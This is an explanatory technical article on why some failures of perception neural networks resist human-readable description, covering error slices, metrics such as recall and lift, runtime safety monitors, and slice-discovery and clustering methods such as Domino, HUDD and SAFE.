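# Failures of perception models that people cannot interpret, and the limits of explainable safety monitors

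## Perception models, their failures and the monitors that watch them

A perception model is a learned component that turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into statements about the world, such as "car at this position". Automated cars, experimental aircraft landing systems and programs that read medical scans all rely on such models. All of them make errors, and they make more in some conditions than in others. For example, a car detector that works well by day may miss far more cars on dark, hazy nights. An engineer who spots that pattern can describe it, collect more night images, or bar the system from driving in such conditions. Other errors follow no pattern that an engineer can describe. Some cluster in the network's internal numbers even though people can't see what the images have in common, and some don't cluster at all. This matters for safety monitors with human-readable rules,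 because someone must be able to state a rule before a monitor can check it.

### What a model computes

A modern perception model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels that people attached to example images, so nobody writes the rules by which the model recognises a car. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch write in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that people can neither formally analyse nor interpret most of the features a network learns this way.

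In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to locate the four corners of a runway in images from the landing approach. The network cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and, layer by layer, turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. A final stage with only about 1,500 weights computes the corner positions from the embeddings, so the earlier layers must do nearly all of the recognition. Inspecting the 384 numbers one at a time reveals little, because single numbers do not represent concepts such as blue sky or haze. Valentin and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that such a concept corresponds to a direction in the 384-dimensional space, which is a fixed mixture of many of the numbers.

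Similar inputs tend to have embeddings that lie close together, but a network learns only the distinctions that help with its task, so the inputs it places close together can differ from those people consider similar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and their embeddings overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure scored only 0.537 at separating dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

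Engineers cannot test a perception model on every image it could receive. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows more than 10^362,000 different images. Almost all of these are noise, but there are still too many plausible scenes to test. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a single intersection. A description for route planning lists lanes, signs and road users, but a description for a camera must also include light, weather, colours and textures, and at the level of pixels the possibilities are practically infinite. Engineers therefore have to test on a sample, which will miss some cases. Many detection datasets, for instance, contain no electric scooters, and a detector trained on them would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

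This problem matters more in safety work than in other fields because safety work tolerates so few failures. Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, and its software standard already states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Engineers compensate for this in ordinary programs by specifying and reviewing every step, but a trained network has no specified steps to review. Valentin and colleagues point out that a test score does not readily show whether a model has learned something general or exploits an accidental regularity in the images.

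### Regions, clusters and slices

The input space of a model is the set of all inputs it could receive. A failure region is a part of that space where the model errs much more often than it does on average, whether or not anyone has observed errors there. A failure cluster is a finite set of observed failures grouped by some measure of similarity. A cluster is evidence of a failure region, but it can be poor evidence, because clustering algorithms usually return clusters even when the model has no systematic weakness. A region is describable if a short statement in human terms covers most of it and little else. It is opaque until someone finds such a statement.

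Engineers also cut up the test data directly. A slice is a subset of the data on which they measure performance separately, for example all frames with snow. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding weak spots in object detectors and related models, gives the traditional criterion for an error slice S:

E[ℓ(u) | u ∈ S] − E[ℓ(u)] > τ

Here u is one unit of evaluation, such as a single car in an image, ℓ(u) is the model's error on it, and τ is a threshold that the engineer picks. The criterion is met when the average error inside the slice exceeds the overall average by more than τ. *GH-ESD* instead looks for error that rises steadily as an image fits a hypothesis more closely, because a hard line between members and non-members is sensitive to noise.

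*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) keeps the threshold on excess error and also requires the members of the slice to be as coherent as possible, so that the slice is easier to interpret. Coherence helps whoever is debugging the model, but an incoherent set of failures can be just as dangerous to the people in the car. There is still a practical reason to favour coherent slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that some slices reflect noisy failures with no systematic cause, and that going through all of them takes too long.

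Real slices are messier than the definitions suggest. Experts used *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for validating vision models, to examine a car detector in which the tool had found 13 slices. Two of them mostly showed cars in commercial settings such as exhibitions, typically with the bonnet open, a description an engineer can use. Another contained cars half hidden behind buses, fences or other cars. The likely cause there was poor labelling, so the detector may not have been as weak on these images as it appeared.

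### Three boundaries

People who ask whether a model "should work" on an image may have any of three different boundaries in mind.

People write down a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to operate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an ODD for a runway detector. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway (at most three nautical miles out and at most four degrees off to the side, among other limits), and it must be clear daylight without fog or rain.

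The training distribution is the source of the training images. An input unlike those images is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not the model gets it right. The boundary between in-distribution and OOD is blurry. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. No step in that series marks where the photographs stop being in-distribution.

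The third boundary belongs to the individual model. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is in fact correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) is correct}

Retraining the network changes D_f, even if the task and data stay the same. A failure region is a part of the input space where inputs outside D_f are unusually common, though it normally also contains many inputs inside D_f.

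For any two of these boundaries, an image can fall inside either one and outside the other. The table gives an example image for each case. Two of the images come from a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

| Image | Inside | Outside | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in winter clothes, for an all-season detector trained in summer | ODD | training distribution | Ferreira and colleagues |
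| A training image of a runway from outside the approach cone | training distribution | ODD | Dario and colleagues |
| A heavily over-brightened cat that the classifier still labels "cat" | model scope | training distribution | Guérin and colleagues |
| An unaltered test photograph of a frog that the classifier gets wrong | training distribution | model scope | Guérin and colleagues |
| A dog crossing a city street, for a model with no class for dogs | ODD | model scope | Ferreira and colleagues |
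| A runway in artificial fog that the detector still finds | model scope | ODD | Dario and colleagues |

Such cases are not rare. Dario and colleagues compared their 12,212 training images with the approach cone, found that only 7,868 (64%) lay inside it, and discarded the rest before training. Their detector then made an error on about 20% of ordinary test images, on 24% of the same images with light artificial fog, and on 29% with the heaviest fog. The written ODD excludes fog altogether, but the detector still handled most of the foggy images correctly.

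The frog is the worrying case because nothing about the image looks unusual. Guérin and colleagues measured how much such errors matter by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every image from a foreign source and accepts every ordinary test image. They tested it on 27 combinations of datasets, with two networks each. When the foreign images showed objects of unknown classes, every one of them counted as an error, but the detector still caught less than 93% of all errors in the median case. It did worse when the foreign images were corrupted or deliberately manipulated. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images. Their share depends on how many foreign images the test contains, so they would make up a larger part of the total on a road where strange scenes are rarer than in these tests.

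Nobody can list the members of D_f, since that would take the right answer for every possible input. Which inputs belong to it also depends on what counts as correct. A common rule for detectors accepts a predicted box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover; Dario and colleagues require 70%. A strict rule makes sense for a landing system because, according to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels in a runway corner can shift the estimated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues also use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for images in which the network's internal representation lacks the runway features that its answer relies on. The network can still get a corner wrong when all of those features are present.

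### What a monitor can watch

Since testing cannot rule out errors, engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the model in operation and rejects outputs that fail a check. The system can then hand over to a human, use another sensor or slow down. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by what they observe: the model's input, its internal state or its output. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists the same three targets.

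Input monitors check inputs before the model processes them. One that Dario and colleagues built measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any value is more extreme than nearly all those in the training data. Another compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. A person can read and check both rules. The cone monitor covers only part of the operational design domain, which also requires clear weather, because the dataset doesn't record weather. Ferreira and colleagues note that input monitors use no information about the particular model they protect, which makes it hard for them to predict that model's errors.

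Monitors of the internal state look at embeddings or other intermediate values. A simple kind records the range of each value over correct detections in the training data. These ranges form a set of boxes in a high-dimensional space, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input falls outside all of them. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a monitor for missed persons that compares the detector's features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treats a wide angle between the two as a sign of a possible failure. Such monitors can use the model's own representation of the image, but they can require a lot of computation, and researchers have no settled way of choosing which layer to watch. A safety engineer also cannot interpret an alarm such as "value 212 left its usual range". Valentin and colleagues try to address this by first translating the embeddings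 into patterns that people recognise, such as threshold markings and tarmac edges.

Output monitors check the perception model's output. They may reject detections with low confidence, boxes of implausible size, or objects that flicker in and out between frames. These checks take little compute, but a confidence threshold misses the wrong answers that networks often give with high confidence. A monitor that checks only the boxes in a single frame also can't detect a missed car, because the model drew no box for it.

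Monitors on either side of this division also differ in whether people can follow their alarms. An explainable monitor raises alarms that follow from rules or features a person can read and check, while a high-dimensional monitor decides from raw inputs or embeddings with hundreds of dimensions or more. Either kind can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) assigns runtime monitoring the further role of checking during operation whether that argument still holds.

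### An invented car detector

Engineers test a hypothetical car detector on 100,000 frames, each with exactly one car, and it misses 2,000 of them, or 2%. All the numbers are invented. Because each frame has one car, every frame is either a hit or a miss, and the example ignores false alarms. The engineers sort the misses into three groups.

All 900 misses in Group A are among the 10,000 frames tagged "night, low contrast". The detector misses 9% of the cars in those frames and about 1.2% in the other 90,000 frames. The tagged frames are therefore an error slice for any threshold τ below seven percentage points, and the tag serves as the slice's description. It shows where these misses happen but doesn't explain why the detector found the other 9,100 cars under the same tag.

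Group B has 600 misses that sit close together in the embedding, and people who look through the frames find no obvious name for them. To tell whether this is a failure region, we also need to know how many frames in the same neighbourhood the detector got right. The miss rate is 60% if the neighbourhood holds 1,000 frames in total, but 2%, the same as everywhere else, if it holds 30,000. In the second case, the cluster is not a failure region.

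Group C has 500 misses scattered across the embedding. They could be labelling mistakes or blurred frames. They could also come from many small failure regions, each so rare that it produces only a few misses in 100,000 frames.

Suppose the engineers take the case to a certifier, who must accept or reject the argument that the car is safe to drive. Group A accounts for 45% of the known misses. The engineers can describe it accurately, show the certifier the frames, and build a readable monitor that rejects frames of that kind. What may the certifier conclude from the engineers' explanation of Group A?

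## When a failure region can be described in human terms

The certifier can start by checking whether "night, low contrast" describes Group A well. This requires measuring the share of the group's misses that the phrase covers and the detector's error rate on all frames that fit the phrase.

### Recall, precision and lift

A description draws its terms from an attribute vocabulary, a fixed set of human terms such as weather, time of day and object size. Let F be the failures in a cluster, D the frames for which a statement in this vocabulary is true, and e the model's error rate over all frames. Then:

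recall = |F ∩ D| / |F|

precision = (errors in D) / |D|

lift = precision / e

Recall is the share of the cluster's failures that the statement covers. Precision is the error rate among the frames that fit the statement, and lift is precision divided by the average error rate. A cluster is describable if some statement of at most k terms reaches chosen minimums for recall and lift. The cluster is only a sample of the failure region, so the statement should also keep its lift on new images. For Group A, "night, low contrast" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 9% and a lift of 4.5.

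Either condition alone is too easy to meet. "The frame contains a car" has perfect recall but a lift of 1. A statement that fits only two frames, both misses, has a lift of 50 but covers almost none of the misses. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, point out that putting all the errors into one slice is another trivial answer. That slice has an error rate of 100%, but an engineer learns nothing from it beyond what was already in the list of errors. A fixed vocabulary rules this out because it has no term for "the detector fails here".

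Researchers choose the thresholds. Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly require an error rate of 1.5 times the average and allow two attributes per statement. In *PRIME*, a method that describes failures by tags, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) mainly consider statements of up to four tags. A statement must fit at least 30 images, and accuracy on them must fall by a set amount (30 percentage points in one run). Removing any tag must also raise accuracy by a minimum amount, such as five percentage points for a three-tag statement. One of their classifiers recognised 86% of ape photographs overall. On new photographs it recognised about 70% of the apes when one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black" applied, about 56% when two did, and 41% when all three did. Rezaei and colleagues set no minimum recall and treat coverage as a separate question, so a statement can meet their criteria and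 still account for few of the failures.

Another common criterion compares the slice with the remaining data instead of the average. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write it as

e(S_{y, attr}) ≫ e(S_{y, ¬attr})

where y is the true class and e(·) is the error rate on images of that class with or without the attribute. The choice of comparison matters for large slices, which pull the average towards themselves. Group A's error rate is 4.5 times the average but more than seven times the rate in the other frames. The sign ≫ has no fixed numerical meaning. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues required a gap of at least ten percentage points.

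Slices with higher lift often have lower recall. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a classifier on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits, and counted any answer other than "person" as an error. The error rate was 5.56%. Among slices defined by two of the dataset's own labels, women in hats had the highest error rate, at 69%. That is a lift of about 12, but the slice contains only about 18% of all the errors. "Hat, not bald" has a lift of about 8 and contains about 38%. The classifier often answered "artifact" instead of "person", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. "Not bald" can add little to "hat", and the rule that every tag must contribute to the description is meant to remove such tags.

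### A tight cluster with a useless description

Suppose the engineers search for a phrase that describes Group B, the 600 misses that lie close together in the embedding. The best they find is "urban, daytime, parked cars", which fits 450 of the 600 misses but also fits 30,000 frames across the test set.

| | "Night, low contrast" (Group A) | "Urban, daytime, parked cars" (Group B) |
|---|---|---|
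| Frames that fit | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Misses in those frames | 900 | 540 |
| Recall | 100% | 75% |
| Precision | 9% | 1.8% |
| Lift | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Error rate in all other frames | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The detector does slightly better on urban daytime frames with parked cars than elsewhere. The phrase covers most of Group B, but it describes ordinary city driving and doesn't identify what is special about these misses. A monitor that rejected every such frame would discard about 55 correct detections for each miss it prevented, compared with about ten for the Group A phrase.

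People who look only at failures can easily miss this. Someone who opens ten images from Group B will find parked cars on a city street by day in seven or eight of them, and may well accept that phrase as a description of the group. They will notice the mistake only if they count the frames that fit the phrase but that the detector got right.

Whether Group B is a real failure region still depends on the correct detections nearby, even though the phrase is useless. Gannamaneni and colleagues found a similar cluster when they ran Spotlight, which looks for areas of high error in a model's own embedding, on the CelebA classifier. Its top cluster held 4,050 portraits, had an error rate of 92%, and contained about a third of all the classifier's errors. They compared a sample with other portraits and found it hard to say what set the cluster apart. The cluster's overlap with each of the five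 worst labelled slices was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical. Spotlight looks for high error, so the 92% partly reflects how the cluster was chosen. A description of the cluster may also exist that they didn't find by inspecting a sample.

### Coherence, cause and readable rules

Group B is coherent in that its images lie close together. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* measures this kind of coherence without using verbal descriptions of the images. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and calculates the average number of links that stay inside the slice. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, which introduces a slice discovery method called Domino, instead calls a slice coherent if it matches a concept people understand. It also warns that discovered slices often match no concept a domain expert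 would recognise, and that people can miss what the images have in common.

A group of images that seems coherent to people may not be close together in a model's embedding. Rezaei and colleagues compared distances between CelebA portraits in the embedding of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Two portraits that shared at least five of the dataset's 40 human attributes still had a 34% chance of being farther apart than two random portraits. If shared attributes had no bearing on distance, the chance would be 50%. A method that looks only for tight clusters can therefore miss a group that people can describe easily.

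A good description of a failure region may not name the cause. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) studied a model that marks the pixels belonging to pedestrians in simulated street scenes. The simulator uses a stock of 3D pedestrian figures, and the model did poorly on two of them, numbers 9 and 23. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, figure 9 trailed the four best figures by 0.16 to 0.18. The researchers then paired each pedestrian with the most similar one of another figure, matching on distance, visibility, size and position. The gap for figure 9 almost vanished (−0.03 to 0.05), while the gap for figure 23 grew from about 0.18–0.20 to 0.22–0.24. Figure 9 probably did poorly because it tended to appear in difficult situations, so more training images of it would be a poor remedy. Figure 23 seems to be a real weakness, although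 matching can only account for recorded properties.

Liu and colleagues deliberately introduced a cause of failure by flipping 30% of the positive labels on frontal chest X-rays. They trained classifiers on the altered data, then used their method to find words typical of the errors. The word "portable" came up repeatedly. In this dataset it indicates frontal images, so it helps find the failures. But a hospital that double-checked only portable X-rays would miss any frontal images taken on other equipment.

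A description that only correlates with the cause of the failures can be enough for a monitor, as long as the correlation holds. An engineer who wants to repair the model or use it in another city needs to know more. For example, they can't tell from "night, low contrast" whether better headlights would help.

A rule can also be readable without describing anything people can picture. An invented example is "entropy below 5.1, saturation above 0.62, edge density between 0.03 and 0.05". Although anyone can check whether a frame meets these conditions, hardly anyone could say what such frames look like or go out and photograph more of them. A rule that contains a number can still be easy to picture, as in an example from Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues in which a pedestrian is male and more than 90% hidden. A term belongs in the attribute vocabulary only if people can tell by looking at an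 image whether it applies. Some explainable monitors, including those built on fuzzy rules (rules whose conditions can hold to a degree), can therefore have readable rules without describing a failure region in human terms.

### How many groups have a short description?

A counting argument suggests that short descriptions are rare. It goes as follows.

1. The vocabulary has 40 yes/no attributes, as many as CelebA.
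2. A description joins one, two or three attributes with "and", and it can affirm or deny each of them. This gives 80 + 3,120 + 79,040 = 82,240 descriptions.
3. Each description picks out exactly one subset of a given set of images.
4. A set of only 100 images has 2^100 subsets, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

At most 82,240 of these subsets can have an exact description, so nearly all of them have none.

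A description only has to match a subset closely, so the argument has to allow for some mistakes. Suppose a description may get up to ten of the 100 images wrong, either by omitting a member of the subset or by including a non-member. Each description then matches about 1.9 × 10^13 subsets, but all the descriptions together still match at most one subset in about 790 billion. With 20 mistakes allowed, they match at most one in about 22,000. With around 30 allowed, the bound no longer excludes any subsets.

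Adding words to the vocabulary doesn't help much either. With 1,000 attributes there are about 1.3 billion descriptions of up to three terms, still far fewer than the 2^100 possible subsets of 100 images. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the general result that in any fixed language, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a description at least k bits shorter than the string. A subset of 100 images can be written as a string of 100 bits, one for each image, so at most one subset in about 524,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than its string.

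The obvious objection is that a model's failures are not random. Most of the 2^100 subsets contain about half the images, with no pattern to which ones, and no useful detector fails like that. Goldblum and colleagues make this point about data in general. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets, and the labels shrank so much that they could rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, and that language models have this bias even before training. A detector that has learned fairly simple patterns from an orderly world should often fail in orderly ways, for example in the dark. The search by Rezaei and colleagues supports this. In 88,400 animal photographs, it found 132 failure modes that a few tags could describe.

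The objection is correct that counting subsets cannot show that most real failure regions are opaque, because counting ignores how failures arise. The weaker conclusion still holds, because whether a pattern is simple depends on the language used to describe it. Goldblum and colleagues define the complexity of data as the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed language. A pattern that is simple in terms of a network's 384 internal numbers may have no short equivalent in 40 human attributes. Engineers who know that a model fails systematically therefore cannot assume that a description exists. They have to find one and measure its recall and lift. The count of 132 failure modes doesn't show how often they will succeed, because we cannot work out from it what share of all the failures the tags covered.

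### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a car detector fails only when ten attributes coincide, including night, rain, a wet road, oncoming headlights and a dark car. This region is opaque if a description is limited to three terms but describable if it can use ten, so a claim that a region is opaque should state the limit. Research on how people learn rules gives one reason to keep the limit low. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman had people learn from examples which imaginary amoebas belonged to a species. Across 41 logical types of rule, people did worse as the shortest formula for the rule grew longer. Formula length, together with whether the species was the smaller or the larger group, explained about half of the variation in their scores. However, his rules used at most four features, and people had to work them out and remember them.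 A certifier with a written checklist could apply ten terms to a frame without much trouble, though noticing such a pattern would be far harder.

Long descriptions also match few frames. If each of the ten attributes independently holds for half of all frames, all ten hold for about 98 of the 100,000 test frames. At Group A's miss rate, that leaves about nine misses to learn from. Sometimes a new word can shorten the description, as "roadworks" can replace cones, barriers, temporary signs and narrowed lanes. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs work less well because the list of concepts in an operational design domain is never complete.

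Some descriptions work only for experts. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and can hide a tumour. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) had an experienced radiologist and a member of their own team sort mammograms into high and low density, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.9. If a cancer detector failed on dense tissue, radiologists could describe the failure region as "dense tissue", but most laypeople could not tell which images the term applied to. Whether a region can be described therefore also depends on who describes it, and in safety work that should be the people who have to apply the term. The best sign that a term means something is that independent experts apply it to the same images, though two raters, one of them an author of the study, are a small sample.

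The hardest case is a pattern that people recognise on sight but cannot put into words. Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell normal from abnormal better than chance, an ability that researchers call "gist". Carrigan and colleagues review experiments in which radiologists did this but located the abnormality no better than chance. Radiologists could also do it, though less well, from images of the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists on mammograms that doctors had read as normal, from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* describes one hypothesis, that the signal comes from the texture of the whole breast, so radiologists would have no specific location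 to point to.

This evidence has limits. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) again found that radiologists beat chance and untrained observers, but the signal was weak. Carrigan and colleagues note that the earlier experiments counted a click just outside a tumour as a miss, and that a lucky guess that a tumour is present can look like detecting it without knowing where it is. In their own test, 12 experienced readers did get some information about where a mass was from brief glimpses. This criticism applies less to images that contain no visible tumour.

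A region that people can recognise but not describe is opaque under the definition, because there is no statement whose recall and lift anyone could measure. The radiologists' judgements are still useful, and engineers can test them as they would a high-dimensional monitor, by measuring how many failures a panel catches and how many correct results it rejects. But the certifier would have to rely on those results, since the panel cannot give the certifier a rule to check.

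## Grouping failures first and naming the groups afterwards

Recall and lift can only test a description that someone has already proposed. Engineers without one can group the failures in an embedding and then look for a name for each group. This helps most when nobody recorded the relevant attribute. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from chest X-rays. Models trained to detect a collapsed lung relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Many X-ray datasets don't record who has a drain, so a search through their recorded attributes would not have found this weakness.

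### Domino's three steps

Domino first converts each test image into an embedding, using a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups and estimates where each group lies. This mixture model also uses each image's true label and the classifier's prediction. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, who later adapted Domino to medical images, the fitting procedure maximises

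L = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(u_i | S_j) · [P(y_i | S_j) · P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

Here u_i is the embedding of image i, y_i its true label, ŷ_i the prediction, and S_j the j-th group. The exponent γ sets how much errors count relative to similarity. For example, a missed car might lie equally close to two equally large groups that contain only cars. The classifier misses 90% of the cars in the first group and 10% in the second. With γ = 1, the missed car fits the first group nine times better. With γ = 10, the value Liu and colleagues used, it fits about 3.5 billion times better. A high γ therefore produces groups with more errors, but the images in each group may have less in common.

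In the third step, Domino compares the group's average embedding with the embeddings of many candidate phrases and picks the closest one. When Stanford AI Lab ran Domino on a widely used image classifier, the classifier seemed to perform poorly on photos of racing cars and photos taken from inside a car. The second weakness would hardly matter to a company that builds automated cars, because the cars' cameras face outwards.

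Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from portraits, everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they chose an attribute from the dataset's annotations and caused a classifier to do badly on it by making examples with the attribute rare, correlating the attribute with the class, or corrupting the labels. Each of these planted slices had a name, but Domino recovered only 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the cases.

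Domino can attach a phrase to every group it returns because one phrase is always the closest, but that phrase may still describe the group poorly. For Group B it might be "cars parked on a city street", and the third step would not show that this phrase has a lift below 1.

### Sorting a pile of failures

Safety engineers often start with a set of images on which a model failed and need to know how many different problems the set contains. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of grouping such images. They built on two of their own methods, HUDD (2021) and SAFE (2022).

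HUDD works as follows:

1. It traces the network's output for each failing image back through the layers and scores how much each internal value contributed. The scores for one layer form a heatmap.
2. It measures the distance between the heatmaps of every two images.
3. It starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
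4. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they share.
5. HUDD picks out new, unlabelled images that resemble the clusters. Engineers label them and HUDD retrains the network.

SAFE replaces the heatmaps with features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It compresses these features and clusters them with DBSCAN, which groups points in dense areas and treats isolated points as noise. SAFE can therefore leave some failures out of its clusters, whereas HUDD assigns every failure to one.

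Neither method groups the images the network got right, so an engineer may see that a cluster consists of child seats with a bag in them but still has to count how many such seats the network recognises correctly.

To compare the 99 variants, Attaoui and colleagues needed failures with known causes. They took images that six car-related networks had handled correctly and added one of nine defects to each, such as blur, darkness, a face mask or sunglasses. The networks' tasks included tracking a driver's gaze, finding an unattended child and locating other cars. They then measured each cluster's purity, the largest share of its images with the same added defect. They counted a defect as covered if it appeared in at least 90% of the images in some cluster.

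The recommended variant combines features from an existing network, a compression method called UMAP, and DBSCAN. Its clusters averaged 94.3% purity and covered 96.7% of the planted causes on average. It needed 174 clusters for 28 combinations of network and defect, so engineers would look at about six clusters per combination. Variants that used k-means, which divides the data into a chosen number of compact groups, returned far fewer clusters but missed more causes.

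Rare causes were harder to find. When the researchers varied how often each defect occurred, the recommended variant covered every frequent cause but only 85% of the infrequent ones. No variant did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures. Images of a rare defect were labeled as noise or spread across other clusters. If Group C consists of many small failure regions, these methods would probably miss them in the same way.

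### Searching for compact slices

Clustering algorithms divide up the data and only indirectly favour coherent groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* turns coherence into part of the objective. Working from nearest-neighbour links in CLIP's embedding, its algorithm gives image i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij, subject to Σ_i w_i ≤ αn

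where ℓ_i is the model's error on image i, q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of images. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards links within the slice. The engineer chooses λ, which sets the balance between them, and α, the largest share of the data that the slice may contain. The images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another one, the engineer removes these images and runs the algorithm again.

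The researchers compared the two methods on 886 of the test cases that grew out of the Domino project. The new algorithm's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted slice 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the kind of weakness, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. The researchers also applied the algorithm to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes. The detector's average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 71.4 for pedestrians overall but 53.8 in the slice the algorithm found. The sampled images from this slice all showed night scenes. Images chosen only for their high error had no obvious pattern.

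The algorithm doesn't name the slices it finds, so "at night" came from people who looked at the pictures. It also selects a coherent slice over a less coherent one where the model performs worse. For traffic lights, the older method Spotlight found a slice with a score of 46.3, while the compact slice scored 57.3. The researchers put more weight on coherence because they want slices that people can interpret. A safety engineer might prefer to know about the lower-scoring slice, even if its images have less in common.

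### Where the names come from

Liu and colleagues take their names from radiology reports and image metadata. For each word t they compute

DS(t) = μ_err(t) − μ_ref(t)

where μ_err(t) measures how characteristic the word is of reports in the error slice, and μ_ref(t) does the same for correctly classified images of the same class. This comparison guards against the mistake in the Group B phrase, because words that are just as common among the successes cancel out. But the method can only propose words that someone wrote in a report or that the metadata contain. It also ranks the words in any slice, so there will be a top word whether or not it describes the slice.

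A newer approach is to show the images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried this at the Dutch research organisation TNO to speed up the verification of image classifiers. They embedded and clustered all the test images, including those the classifier got right, so engineers could see each cluster's error rate directly. They then gave the vision-language model a collage of ten images from each cluster and asked for five descriptive words.

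On 887 photographs of dogs, the method formed nine clusters, including dogs in snow and dogs at a show. The classifier did worst on a cluster of 14 images, where its accuracy was 71%, or about four errors. The description of that cluster mentioned cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur. The method left 469 photographs (53%) out of any cluster. The classifier's accuracy on them was 91%, close to its overall average of 90%, and they contain about 42 of the roughly 84 errors, calculated from the published accuracies. These errors resemble Group C, since the method neither groups nor explains them.

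The method did less well on 289 images of military vehicles taken from three videos from Ukraine. In the worst cluster, the classifier was right on only 44% of 57 images, and these errors made up about half of its total. The vision-language model described this cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". These words don't distinguish the cluster from other images, since every image has a background and some lighting. When Alblas and colleagues looked more closely, they found that nearly all the images came from one poor-quality video. People could therefore describe the cluster even though the model had not, so a useless label is weak evidence that a failure region is opaque.

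*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses language even earlier, before grouping the failures. A vision-language model processes selected frames from around each failure and writes an explanation. A language model then sorts the explanations into named categories, repeats the sorting with differently worded instructions, and merges the results. It then assigns each failure to a category and marks those that fit none as outliers.

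The researchers first tested the method on recordings of kitchen robots for which experts had defined eight types of failure. Its categories covered all eight, but its explanations of individual failures were less reliable. They agreed with the experts' explanations for 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones, according to a language model used as a judge. On 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, the method produced categories such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, which match an official American classification of crashes. People were driving these cars, so the categories describe human driving rather than the errors of a perception model.

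Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a vision-language model can write a plausible explanation that is wrong. Their method is also limited for opaque failures because it groups the explanations instead of the images. A pattern missing from the explanations cannot form a category, and failures that share it may end up as outliers or scattered among categories with plausible names.

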